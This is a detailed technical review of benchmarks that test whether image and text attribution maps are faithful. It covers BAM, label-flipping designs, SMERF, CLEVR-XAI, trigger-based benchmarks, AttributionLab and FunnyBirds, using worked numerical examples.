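In the November version of the paper, removing the objects from the scenes raises the scene network's accuracy from 94.0% to 95.5%, which eliminates a quarter of its errors. The July version reported a slight fall, to 93.6%. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error of each accuracy is only about a quarter of a percentage point, so Yang and Kim presumably changed the network or the test between versions.

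The November paper is also inconsistent about how often the scene network became more confident. Its text gives 86.7% of the images, but its table gives 79.5% for the scene network and 86.7% for the object network. Confidence rose in most images either way.

The objects were therefore distractors that affected the output. Part of the effect came from the scenery they hid, but the network may also have responded to the objects themselves. If a dog lowers the score for "bedroom" by 2 and a lamp raises it by 1, the dog has the larger effect, and a method that gives it a large magnitude would be correct.

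### Leaving out negative attributions

BAM counts only positive attributions. If a signed method gives the dog −2 and the lamp 1, BAM changes the −2 to 0, so the method gets the same score as one that found no effect of the dog. A method that reports only magnitudes would give the dog 2 and get a worse score, although it measured the same effect.

Dropping the negative values can also reverse a comparison. Suppose two pixels of a dog have attributions of 0.6 and −0.8, and the two pixels of scenery under them have 0.2 each. The dog lowers the score by 0.2, and the scenery raises it by 0.4. But when the negative value is replaced with zero, the dog averages 0.3 and the scenery 0.2, so the input dependence rate counts a false positive.

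Some attribution methods never show negative contributions, so it is hard to treat all methods alike. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) includes separate measures for these methods, so methods that do show negative contributions can get credit for finding a distractor.

### A dog in front of blank sky

The input dependence rate assumes that in every image the scenery under the object mattered more than the object. This is probably true when a dog covers the middle of a bed, but it can easily be false when the dog covers blank sky.

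Suppose the corn in a picture adds 8 to the score for "corn field", and the sky adds 0.1. A yellowish dog pasted over the sky adds 0.4, because its coat looks slightly like corn. A correct map gives the region 0.4 with the dog and 0.1 without it. The rate counts this increase as a false positive.

Yang and Kim's confidence figures indicate how often this might happen. Let *r* be the score from the rest of the image, *d* the dog's contribution and *s* the contribution of the scenery under it. If contributions simply add up, then

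score without dog − score with dog = (*r* + *s*) − (*r* + *d*) = *s* − *d*

Removing the dog therefore raises the score exactly when *s* is larger than *d*, and a correct map passes under the same condition. If confidence is a fair stand-in for the score, a perfect method would clearly pass in 79.5% or 86.7% of the images. According to the text, confidence stayed roughly the same in the rest, so *s* and *d* would be nearly equal there and tiny differences would decide whether the method passes.

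A perfect method might therefore score below 100%, and a method that scores 95% isn't necessarily better than one that scores 88%. Comparing each pair of maps with the change in score for that pair would be more informative. A method would then pass if it ranked the dog above the sky in the images where the dog contributed more.

### The same score for different reasons

The input independence rate uses a patch that leaves the class scores almost unchanged, on the assumption that the attribution inside the patch should also stay almost the same. But equal scores with and without the patch don't imply that the region it covers contributes equally in both cases.

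When features are redundant, a feature's attribution can correctly change even though the score doesn't. Suppose the score for "bamboo forest" is max(*x*₁, *x*₂), where *x*₁ = 1 measures the bamboo outside the patch and *x*₂ = 0.2 measures the bamboo inside it. If the patch raises *x*₂ to 1, the score stays at 1, but the Shapley value of *x*₂ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 because the bamboo in the patch would now be enough to produce that score alone. The rate would count this correct change as an error.

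Effects can also cancel inside the patch. If the dog picture that Yang and Kim start from lowers the score by 3, their adjustments to its pixels have to raise it by 3 so that the whole patch has no net effect. A map that marks the adjusted pixels as positive evidence is still correct. BAM drops the negative values, so its average includes the positive values but not the negative ones that would offset them.

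In an appendix, Yang and Kim justify the test by saying that the patch moves the image at right angles to the gradient, and that the gradient stays fixed because the model is fixed. The gradient does stay fixed in a linear model, but in a deep network it depends on the image as well as the weights. For example, if a region has two pixels and the score is *x*₁*x*₂, changing the pixels from (1, 4) to (2, 2) leaves the score at 4 but changes the gradient from (4, 1) to (2, 2). The average gradient falls from 2.5 to 2, which is a 20% drop and twice the allowed 10%, even though both gradients are exact.

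Another problem is that the threshold applies to the relative change. A region that goes from 0.02 to 0.03 fails with a change of 50%, while one that goes from 0.60 to 0.65 passes with a change of 8%. In absolute terms, the second change is five times as large and would be easier to see. Yang and Kim also calculated the average relative change and got roughly the same ranking of methods, but that measure also divides by the starting value.

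The test is also narrow in practice. PyPI lists 100 pairs of images for it in the released package, all of them bamboo forests.

### Contrast without accuracy

The model contrast score uses the average attribution inside the object, which doesn't depend on where inside the object the attribution falls.

Suppose a dog covers 100 pixels, 30 of them on its outline, and the object network recognises it by the fur inside the outline. One method gives each outline pixel 0.9 for the object network and 0.2 for the scene network, and gives the fur zero for both. Its averages over the dog are 0.27 and 0.06, so its contrast is 0.21. Another method gives each fur pixel 0.3 for the object network and zero for the scene network, and gives the outline zero for both, so its contrast is also 0.21. The score can't distinguish the method that found the fur from the one that highlighted only the outline.

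A higher contrast isn't always more accurate either. If the correct averages were 0.6 and 0.2, the correct contrast would be 0.4. A method that exaggerated the difference by reporting 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.8 and rank above a method that reported the correct averages. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework*, by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, lists BAM's reliance on comparisons between models as a limitation. This objection applies to the contrast score but not to BAM's two rates, which each use a single network.

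Comparing networks also requires knowing how each one responds to the object, and training history isn't enough to establish that. In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, the watermarked area of an image received about twice the average attribution. All five methods gave it more attribution in networks that had never seen a watermark than in networks that had learned to use one. If we computed BAM's contrast by subtracting attribution in the networks that had never seen a watermark from attribution in those that had learned to use it, every method would get a negative score.

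This doesn't prove that the methods were wrong, because the unfamiliar watermark did affect the outputs of the networks trained without it. Their area under the ROC curve was 0.90 on ordinary images, 0.87 when half the images had a watermark, and 0.85 when the watermark appeared on most dogs and few cats. BAM's main contrast avoids this problem because pasted objects appeared throughout both networks' training.

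### A step in the dog series

For each of the ten dog networks, the table compares two measures of how informative a dog is with the fall in accuracy after Yang and Kim removed the dogs from images of bamboo forests.

| Scene classes with dogs | Probability of bamboo forest, given a dog | Information about the scene class | Fall in accuracy without the dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 100% | 0.47 bits | 19 points |
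| 2 | 50% | 0.72 | 21 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.88 | 15 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.97 | 20 |
| 5 | 20% | 1.00 | 18 |
| 6 | 17% | 0.97 | 14 |
| 7 | 14% | 0.88 | −1 |
| 8 | 13% | 0.72 | 0 |
| 9 | 11% | 0.47 | −1 |
| 10 | 10% | 0 | 2 |

The falls in accuracy are between 14 and 21 points for the first six networks and close to zero for the other four. If Yang and Kim measured each accuracy on about 100 bamboo forest images, the number in the released package, a value of 78% has a standard error of about 4 points. They also trained only one network for each set. The differences among the first six falls could therefore be due to chance.

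Neither measure of information predicts a step. The probability of bamboo forest falls most between the first two networks, where the accuracy figures hardly differ. The third column gives the information in the answer to the question "Is there a dog?". If a share *k* of the classes has dogs, this is

*H*(*k*) = −*k* log₂ *k* − (1 − *k*) log₂(1 − *k*)

The information that a dog's presence or absence gives about an image's class peaks at one bit, when half the classes have dogs, and is the same for one class as for nine. When only bamboo forests have dogs, a dog identifies the class, and when nine classes have dogs, the absence of a dog identifies the remaining one. A network that relied on a dog's absence would mistake a bamboo forest without a dog for the class without dogs, and its accuracy would fall. Accuracy rose by a point, so the network seems not to have used the dog's absence, at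 least for pictures of bamboo.

How much information an object carries about the class therefore doesn't determine whether a network uses it. When dogs appeared in seven classes, their presence gave nearly a full bit of information about the class, but the network apparently didn't need it to classify the images.

The step may depend on which class received dogs seventh. Suppose it was the corn field, and corn was hard for the networks to distinguish from bamboo. A dog would help separate the two only until corn fields had dogs as well. After that, the scenery might be enough to rule out the remaining classes. We can't confirm this from Yang and Kim's accuracies, but we could from a list of the wrong answers. If the explanation is right, the first six networks would have assigned most of the bamboo forests they misclassified to one class.

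In a workshop version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues argue that a network could rely on the background alone, no matter how closely the object correlates with the label. The accuracy figures show that the first six networks didn't rely on it alone, but their argument fits the data well for the networks with dogs in seven, eight and nine classes. DFKI's online review also cites BAM as a synthetic dataset that may allow more than one valid reason for a prediction.

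The networks may not have relied on features specific to dogs. According to PyPI, scenes without dogs in this series contained no pasted object, so a network could have learned to detect the sharp outline of any cut-out. A correct map would then be brightest along that outline. Testing the networks on bamboo forests with pasted backpacks would distinguish the two possibilities.

The step also makes the published correlations less informative. Yang and Kim rank methods by the correlation between their attributions and the ten falls in accuracy. A method that gave the dog one value for the first six networks and a lower value for the other four would have a correlation of 0.97, while a method whose attributions declined in a straight line would reach only 0.87. A high correlation therefore mainly shows that a method separates the two groups of networks, and is weak evidence that it tracks gradual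 changes in importance.

A network can also rely on something being absent. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a watermark at the top of images from one class and at the bottom of images from another. A network could identify the second class because the top is empty, and a correct map would then mark the empty area. Yang and Kim score only the area of the dog in pictures that contain one, so a method could never show that a missing dog mattered and still lose no points.

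### Scaling, size and missed features

BAM rescales each map separately to the range from 0 to 1, which discards real differences in strength.

For example, a dog might have a raw attribution of 25 in the object network, where the map's highest value is 50, and 2.5 in the scene network, where the highest value is 5. Dividing each map by its highest value turns both into 0.5, so the contrast is zero despite the tenfold difference. Rescaling can also reverse the input dependence result. If the region's raw attribution is 2 with the dog and 3 without it, and the maps' highest values are 10 and 20, the raw attribution rises when the dog is removed, but the rescaled value falls from 0.20 to 0.15. Using one scale for all of a method's maps would preserve these differences.

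Large pasted objects favour methods that produce coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM. Domeniconi and colleagues note that the last convolutional layer often produces a grid of only 7 by 7 cells. An object a third of the image's width spans more than two of these cells, and an object half the image's width spans three and a half, so even a coarse Grad-CAM map can place most of its attribution inside the object. An object a twentieth of the image's width would fill about an eighth of one cell, so most of the highlighted area would be background. Domeniconi and colleagues included very small shapes in their dataset for this reason. Yang and Kim found that changing the objects' size had little effect on the contrast scores, but their dataset has no objects nearly this small.

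The three scores also don't test whether an explanation misses features that the network uses. An object detector with no access to the network would have a perfect input dependence rate if it gave every pasted dog zero and all the scenery the same positive value. It would not identify the bed, the window or anything else that the network used to recognise a bedroom.

### Comparisons that hold up

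A strength of the model contrast test is that the object detector would fail it, because its maps would be the same for both networks and the contrast would be zero. The object network must use the object to reach 91.1% accuracy, while the scene network loses no accuracy without it, at least in the November figures. The object therefore matters more to the object network, though its exact importance to either network is unknown. A method that gives the object nearly the same attribution in both networks has missed a large difference, unless the rescaling hid it. The score is much less reliable for ranking two methods that both have a high contrast.

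A coarse version of the dog comparison is also valid. Removing the dog from images of bamboo forests lowers accuracy by 19 points for the network trained with dogs in one class, but by only 2 for the network trained with dogs in all ten. The pasted object clearly mattered more to the first network, whether the networks detected dogs or just the outlines of cut-outs. Yet the maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed between the two networks, which counts against the method.

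The input dependence rate can reveal large failures by methods that estimate contributions. If the scenery contributed more than the dog in at least 79.5% of the images, and a method attributed more to the scenery in only 40%, then the method was wrong on at least 39.5% of the images. This argument doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which measures sensitivity to small changes and can be small on a dog that contributes a great deal.

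Yang and Kim's results on input independence need the most additional evidence. The dog became much brighter in integrated gradients maps while the class scores barely changed, which suggests the maps followed the dog's appearance. To check for effects that cancel out, an experimenter could restore the original scenery under the patch one piece at a time. If no piece changed the score by much, alone or in combination with others, the map would be wrong to highlight the dog. If some pieces raised the score and others lowered it by similar amounts, the map would have marked real effects that cancelled out.

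## If the planted object decides the label, does the network use it and nothing else?

The pasted object gave BAM's scene network no information about the label. In other benchmarks, the planted object is the only thing in the image that predicts the label. The argument for this design is that an accurate network trained on such images must have used the object, so a correct attribution should mark the object and nothing else.

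This reasoning claims both that an accurate network uses the object and that it uses nothing else. An experimenter can guarantee the first claim by making sure that nothing else in the data predicts the label. Accuracy alone can't show that the network uses nothing else.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that introduced ways to evaluate explanations. Of these, 119 compare explanations with a reference that comes with the dataset. The reference consists of human annotations in 69 cases and comes from synthetic data in the other 50. Some synthetic datasets build images from simple shapes and compute the label from the shapes. Others insert a trigger that changes the network's answer, or join several pictures into a mosaic in which only one picture determines the label.

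All these comparisons assume that an accurate network has learned to use the intended evidence, an assumption that is weak for ordinary photographs. The review points out that a synthetic dataset should ideally allow only one valid reason for each label, but that some, such as BAM and the captioned photographs from the TCAV test, allow more than one.

### Labels that the original picture can't predict

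Suppose a cancer centre stamps the time on its X-rays, and every stamped X-ray shows a tumour. A network could read the stamp, or it could ignore the stamp and look for tumours. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues published a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. They took the background as the reference explanation because a network could classify the images from it alone. Zhou and colleagues found that this dataset has the same ambiguity as the X-rays, because a network they trained on it was also accurate when it saw only the animal.

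Their remedy is to make the original picture a poor guide to the label. They keep each label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise, then insert a mark that depends on the new label. For example, take 500 photographs of common terns and 500 of Forster's terns, with *r* = 0.8. On average, 400 photographs of each species keep their label and 100 get the other one. A network that ignores the mark can do no better than name the species, which is right 80% of the time. If *r* were 0.3, its best strategy would be to name the opposite species, which would be right 70% of the time. In general,

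accuracy without the mark ≤ max(*r*, 1 − *r*)

The bound holds because the flips are random. Nothing in a new photograph shows whether its label was flipped, so any answer based on the bird is right with probability *r* or 1 − *r*. With more than two classes, the bound is the largest probability in the table used to reassign labels.

A network can exceed the bound by chance on a finite test set. With 200 test images and *r* = 0.8, a network that ignores the mark and names every species correctly would reach 85% about 4% of the time. With *r* = 0.5, its chance of reaching 95% is below 1 in 10⁴³.

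Zhou and colleagues used *r* = 0.5 to train 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species. In each dataset, they altered only the images with a positive label, using one of five alterations: a watermark, blurring, a change in brightness, a shift in colour or random noise. Seventy percent of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For those networks, they expected nearly all of the attribution to fall inside the altered area, or inside the same area of an unaltered image, since a missing alteration is informative too.

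None of the five attribution methods did this consistently. SHAP, here a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values, did best. When the area covered 40% of the image, SHAP put an average of 69% of its attribution inside it, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods often detected a watermark better than the absence of one. SHAP also did better on conspicuous watermarks than on faint ones, where a person would need the most help.

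### Using the mark without using it alone

The bound proves that these networks used the mark, but not that they ignored the birds. Let *m* be 1 if the image has the mark and −1 if it doesn't, let *b* be 1 for one species and −1 for the other, and suppose that a network computes

score = *m* + 0.45*b*

The sign of the score always matches *m*, so the network classifies every image correctly, but the bird also contributes to every score. With a baseline of zero, the mark's correct attribution is 1/1.45 of the total, or 69%, which equals SHAP's average. If the bird's weight were 0.9, the mark's correct share would be 53%.

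Training pushes the bird's weight down, because with *r* = 0.5 the bird is noise. As with BAM's objects, that pressure weakens once the network is confident. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that other features might distract a network with less than perfect accuracy, but they consider the distraction small because it can cause at most 5% of answers to be wrong. In this example, the bird causes no wrong answers even though it has weight. SHAP may have failed to find the mark's full importance, or some of the networks may have responded to the birds. Swapping the bird while keeping the mark, and recording the score, would help distinguish these explanations.

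For the brightness change, Zhou and colleagues darkened the centre of the photograph, but the darkened centre of a sunny picture can still be brighter than the untouched centre of a gloomy one. A good network would therefore compare the centre with its surroundings. The surroundings would then be a suppressor variable, and the benchmark would penalise a faithful map for marking them.

Zhou and colleagues also tested values of *r* above 0.5, where the bird and the mark both predict the label. They set the expected attribution by computing Shapley values for the network's accuracy. Let *a*(*M*) be its accuracy with only the marked area available, *a*(*O*) its accuracy with only the rest of the image, and *p* its accuracy with both. With neither, accuracy is ½. The two Shapley values are

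*v*(*M*) = ½[*a*(*M*) − ½ + *p* − *a*(*O*)]

*v*(*O*) = ½[*a*(*O*) − ½ + *p* − *a*(*M*)]

The mark determines the label, so *a*(*M*) = *p*, and the relabelling ensures that *a*(*O*) is at most *r*. Dividing *v*(*M*) by the sum of the two values gives the mark a share of at least (2*p* − *r* − ½)/(2*p* − 1). For a perfect network, this minimum is 1.5 − *r*, or 70% when *r* = 0.8. SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as *r* rose, as expected, but its attribution to the other alterations did not show this trend.

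These shares divide up accuracy, whereas a saliency map divides up a score. In the network with score *m* + 0.45*b* and *r* = 0.5, the bird contributes nothing to accuracy, so the target share for the mark is 100%. A method that explains the score correctly would give the mark only 69%.

The same design works for text. Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A network reached 97% accuracy, but its attention weights, which determine how much each word counts in its summary of the review, gave the articles only 8.6% of the total, close to their 7.9% share of the words. This counts against reading attention as an explanation, but it doesn't show that the network used something other than the articles. The network combines each word with its neighbours before it assigns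 the weights, so the representation of "hint" in "a hint of sourness" can contain the article.

### Rules about letters and boxes

Zhou and colleagues planted one decisive feature at a time. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Joon Sik Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) tested what happens when several objects decide the label together. Its benchmark, SMERF, uses black images of 64 by 64 pixels with white objects in random places. The letter can be A, B or absent, and a large box and a small box can each be present or absent, which gives twelve combinations.

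They trained networks on seven rules. Under the two simple rules, the label depends on the large box alone or on the letter alone. One of the five complex rules gives a positive label only if both boxes are present. The other four are conditional. For example, one of them works as follows:

- If the large box is present, the label is 1 with the small box and 0 without it.
- If the large box is absent, the label is 1 for B and 0 for A.

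The training images covered every combination for which the rule defines a label. Kim and colleagues tested the networks on new images of each of these combinations. Accuracy was 100% on every combination under the simple rules and between 90% and 100% under the complex ones. These results rule out many shortcuts. A network that used the letter in place of the large box, for example, would have failed on combinations where the two indicated different labels. But the test images had new positions and no new combinations, so the results don't show that a network would apply its rule to a combination missing from training.

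The main score is the share of attribution that falls on the objects the rule uses, and Kim and colleagues count a score above one half as a success.

| Setting | Share of attribution on the relevant objects |
|---|---|
| Simple rules, black background | Above one half on average for most methods, but not for the gradient, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet or guided backpropagation |
| Complex rules, black background | Mostly below one half on average; integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT narrowly reach it |
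| Simple rules, photographs of baseball stadiums as background | Far below one half for every method in its worst combination |
| Complex rules, stadium background | Lower still in the worst combination |

Under the complex rules, only a version of layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded on every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects, and it did so only on the rule about both boxes. Maps from integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user could not have worked out the rule from them. Adding irrelevant objects lowered the scores even under the simple rules.

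Some of this attribution to irrelevant objects could be correct, because Kim and colleagues verified the networks' answers and not their scores. The conditional rule above shows how the two can differ. Suppose a network adds 1 to its score for a B and subtracts 1 for an A. It also subtracts 0.4 for the large box, adds 3 if both boxes are present, and has an offset of −0.8. It predicts label 1 when the total is positive:

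| Boxes | No letter | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large box | label undefined | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| Large box only | −1.2 | −2.2 | −0.2 |
| Both boxes | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

The network's answers all follow the rule. In an image with the large box and a B, the rule depends on the boxes, so under SMERF a correct attribution falls on the large box and avoids the letter. But the letter changes this network's score by 1, and the box by only 0.4. An accurate map of the score would therefore put most of its attribution on the letter and fail the test. Multiplying all the numbers by 50 would make the network confident about every image without changing these proportions.

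Nobody has shown that SMERF's networks work this way. But 13 of the 15 attribution-method variants tested had their lowest score under this rule on that combination, so it would be worth swapping the letter there and measuring the change in the score. If the score hardly moved, the maps would be wrong. The stadium photographs need a similar check, because a network that looks for white boxes may also respond to signs and floodlights.

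### Questions about rendered scenes

A network that answers questions about images can need different objects in the same image, depending on the question. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses this to avoid training a new network for every rule. Its 10,000 test images each show three to ten objects, such as cubes and spheres, on a grey plane. The network receives an image and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?". The reference explanation for that question is the outline of the sphere, and a different question about the same image has a different reference.

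The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions, each about one object, and 100,000 complex ones that can involve counting or comparing. A network trained on the original CLEVR dataset answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly. The complex questions don't have one obvious reference mask. Suppose a question asks about the other objects that are the same size as a small shiny sphere. The relevant objects might be only the sphere, or the sphere and the other small objects. They might even include all the shiny objects, since the network may have had to consider them to find the sphere. Even a fully specified question doesn't determine how a network works out the answer, so Arras and colleagues made a separate mask for each of these readings.

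For the simple questions, they measured the share of attribution that fell inside the target object:

| Method | All correct answers | Answers with confidence above 0.99999 | Targets of at least 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

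Arras and colleagues think the rise in the last two columns shows that the scores also reflect the network's confidence and the difficulty of the question. That seems right for confidence, but part of the rise for large targets could occur simply because a larger mask covers more of any map. Arras and colleagues chose the best variant of each method by its score on the same masks. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour of the images as its baseline but only 0.27 with a black baseline, so the ranking applies to carefully tuned methods.

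To defend their reference, Arras and colleagues repeated the test with questions about colour, since only the object itself shows its colour. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02. They conclude that the network mainly uses the target object, whatever the question is.

This check is partly circular, because it uses attribution methods to validate the reference used to evaluate them. Similar scores for colour and for other questions could also mean that the methods highlight the object named in the question even when the network uses something more. For instance, an object's shadow can help to reveal its shape but lies outside its mask. Another sphere that almost matches the question might affect the network's output score before the network identifies the right one. This could be tested without any attribution method by changing the colour, size or material of the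 other objects and recording the output score each time.

### Triggers as known causes

A backdoor, or trojan, is a link that an experimenter trains into a network between a particular trigger in the image and a chosen wrong answer. The experimenter can test directly whether the trigger changes the answer by comparing the network's answers to the same photograph with and without it.

In *What Do You See?* (2020), Lin, Lee and Celik used triggers to test seven attribution methods on 36 networks. Only one method could uncover the whole trigger region, and they count the other six as failures. *Unifying VXAI* lists several later benchmarks of this kind. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses triggers because their role in the trained network is clear.

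The role of each part of the trigger is unclear, even though the role of the whole trigger is known. If a network recognises a yellow face by its two eyes, a map that marks only the eyes is correct, but it would fail a test that requires the whole face. Lin and colleagues would need to show that the network used the whole trigger before counting a partial map as a failure.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, blurred the edges of their inserted patches so that the network couldn't use the shortcut of responding to a sharp border instead of the picture inside. They tested 16 attribution methods on images with these patches by correlating each map with the area the patch covered. Few methods clearly outperformed an edge detector. This is strong evidence against using these maps to find a hidden trigger, since a user would want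 the map to highlight the patch.

It is weaker evidence about faithfulness. Some of the triggers worked only in photographs of one class. For example, a green star changed the answer only when it appeared with a wallet. The network had to recognise both the wallet and the star, so a correct map would mark both and correlate less with the star's area. The triggers also varied widely in how often they worked. When a trigger fails to change the answer, there is little reason to expect the map to highlight it.

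### Equally accurate networks can use different evidence

Many models of the same type can be equally accurate while using different information, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect in 2001. High accuracy therefore narrows down what a network might have learned, but often leaves several possibilities.

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that distinguishes squares from circles. The network could reach perfect accuracy by using the whole square, its straight sides or only its corners, because every square has corners and straight sides and no circle has either. The training labels don't favour any of the three, so which one the network uses depends on its design, its starting weights and how easily it learns each pattern.

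The choice can greatly change a method's score. Suppose a square measures 20 by 20 pixels and the network uses only the 3-by-3 block of pixels at each corner. A map that marks exactly those pixels covers 36 of the square's 400. Its intersection over union with the square's mask is only 0.09, even though all of its attribution is inside the square.

Arras and colleagues had recognised that a network might use only part of an object, and designed two scores to allow for this. The share of attribution inside the mask does allow for it, and would be 1 in this example. The other score takes as many top-ranked pixels as the mask contains, here 400, and measures the fraction that are inside it. In the perfect map, every pixel except the 36 in the corner is zero. If the zeros are ranked at random, about 8 of the remaining 364 places go to pixels in the square, and the score is only 0.11.

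Zhang and colleagues also trained a network to demonstrate the problem, using two images, one for each class. The first had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left corner. The second had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right. By design, both objects in each image identified the class, so a benchmark would normally include both in the reference explanation.

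The trained network classified both images correctly. Zhang and colleagues then split each image into two, one with only the central object and one with only the object near the edge. The network was still 100% accurate on the edge objects but only 50% accurate on the central ones, chance level for two classes. They conclude that it had learned to use the edge objects and completely ignored the central ones. A method that correctly marked only the edge objects would therefore lose points for missing half of the planned explanation.

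The experiment clearly shows that perfect accuracy doesn't require a network to use every feature its designer intended. It is too small to show how often this happens, since the training set had only two images. It also doesn't quite prove that the network ignored the central objects. With one test image per class, 50% means that the network gave the same answer to both. Suppose that positive scores mean class 1, the edge object changes the score by 3 in the direction of its class, the central object changes it by 1, and the offset is −1.5:

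| Objects shown | Score for the class 0 image | Score for the class 1 image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −5.5 | 2.5 | 100% |
| Edge object only | −4.5 | 1.5 | 100% |
| Central object only | −2.5 | −0.5 | 50% |

This network has the same accuracies as the one in the experiment, but the central object has a third as much influence as the edge object. The scores would have distinguished it from a network that ignores the centre, although the single-object images were themselves unlike anything in training. Zhang and colleagues concluded that designing the data isn't enough, and built networks with hand-set weights.

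### What held-out tests can rule out

An ordinary test set consists of new images made in the same way as the training images. It can expose a network that memorised its training data, but if several features always occur together, it can't show which of them the network uses. If Zhang and colleagues had used 10,000 images with the same two pairs of objects, a network that used only the edge object would still have labelled every new image correctly. If five features always agree, a network could use any of 31 combinations of them and pass the test.

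Telling which of two features a network uses requires images in which they indicate different labels, such as images with the edge object of one class and the central object of the other. If such images appear only in the test, the network may respond to them erratically. If they also appear in training, with the edge object always determining the label, the network has to learn which object matters. SMERF does this for its letters and boxes, and Zhou and colleagues do it by giving the same species different labels. Both designs give good reason to believe that the network uses the intended object.

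An experimenter can show a large box without a small one, but can't show a square without its corners, because rounding them off makes a different shape. A network trained on rounded squares might learn to use the sides instead, in which case studying it would tell us little about the original network. A planted object can therefore identify the region where the decisive evidence lies, but usually not which pixels in that region the network used. So a benchmark should score how much attribution falls on the object, not how completely the attribution map fills it.

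Images whose features indicate different classes also show only which feature's class the network predicts. In the last table's network, the prediction would always match the edge object when the central object was of the other class, with scores of −3.5 and 0.5, but the central object would still affect both scores.

*Unifying VXAI* repeats a recommendation by Fan and colleagues to evaluate explanations only on images that the network classifies correctly and confidently. This would exclude the one image in ten on which a SMERF network broke its rule in the worst combination. But if the network was confident, the filter would keep every image that it classified correctly in another way, including all the images in the examples above where the bird, the letter or the central object affected the score without changing the answer.

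## Can a part's importance be measured by removing it?

An experimenter can remove a feature from an image and record how far the class score falls, instead of inferring from the training data what the network must have learned. In an ordinary photograph, as in the deletion tests, the score may fall because the removal leaves a hole unlike what the network was trained on.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoided this problem by rendering cartoon birds with 3D graphics software and training networks on some birds with missing parts.

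### Birds with exchangeable parts

All birds in the dataset have the same body but can differ in five parts. There are 4 types of beak, 6 of wings, 4 of feet, 3 of eyes and 9 of tail, which makes 2,592 possible birds. Hesse and colleagues chose 50 of these at random as classes and rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images, varying the viewpoint, the lighting and the objects in the background.

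To remove a beak, the software renders the same scene without it, so the new image shows whatever the beak had hidden. Hesse and colleagues removed between zero and five random parts from each bird in half of the training images. A bird with missing parts can fit several classes, so the training target gives equal probability to every class that has all the remaining parts. Removing a part therefore has a definite meaning in these images, and training has shaped the network's output for birds without a beak.

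The importance of a part *p* in an image *x* is

importance of *p* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *p*)

where *f* is the score of the bird's class. For example, a network might give a complete bird a score of 12:

| Part | Score without it | Importance | Attribution inside the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 4.0 | 8.0 | 0.25 |
| Wings | 5.0 | 7.0 | 0.30 |
| Beak | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| Eyes | 11.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
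| Feet | 11.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The last column shows a map's total attribution over each part's pixels. In this map, the wings rank above the tail and the eyes above the beak, so four parts are each one rank out of place. Spearman's rank correlation is then 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.8.

The single-deletion score rescales this correlation ρ to ½ + ½ρ and averages it over the test images. The example map gets 0.9, and a random order gets 0.5 on average. Because the score depends only on the order of the parts, a map that gave the wings 0.90 and divided the remainder among the other parts in the same order would also get 0.9, although it would misstate how much the tail matters.

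### Tests for lists of parts

The other tests need a list of the parts that are important according to an explanation. For an attribution map, these are the parts that each hold more than a set share of the total attribution.

- **Sufficient parts.** Some sets of parts are enough to identify a class. The test takes the sufficient set that best matches the list and measures what fraction of it the list contains.
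- **Keeping the listed parts.** The experimenter removes all the other parts, and the network should still predict the same class.
- **Removing the listed parts.** The network should now predict a different class.
- **Irrelevant parts.** The experimenter removes each part and each background object in turn. Anything whose removal lowers the score by less than 5% counts as unimportant, and the method loses points for listing it.
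- **Other classes.** The experimenter picks two other classes that each share two parts with the bird, with no part in common between the pairs. Each class's map should favour the parts that belong to that class.

The sufficient-parts test takes its correct answers from the dataset rather than the network, so a method can get a perfect score for listing parts the network doesn't use. Tests that remove parts would often catch this mistake.

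### Results by method

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of explanation method and network. The table gives the single-deletion score, then an overall score that combines all six tests. RISE repeatedly hides random regions of an image and rates regions as more important if the network's output score was high when they were visible. VGG16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them.

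| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.59 / 0.81 | 0.65 / 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.70 / 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.56 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.64 | 0.51 / 0.57 |

Integrated gradients did best on average among the methods that work on any of these networks. All the methods were better at finding important parts than at ranking them. On ResNet-50, even integrated gradients' score of 0.59 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.18.

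LIME's overall score of about 0.3 is misleadingly low because Hesse and colleagues entered zero for two of the six tests. Those two tests need graded scores, and LIME's maps, as used here, only divide pixels into important and unimportant. On the other four tests, LIME did about as well as integrated gradients.

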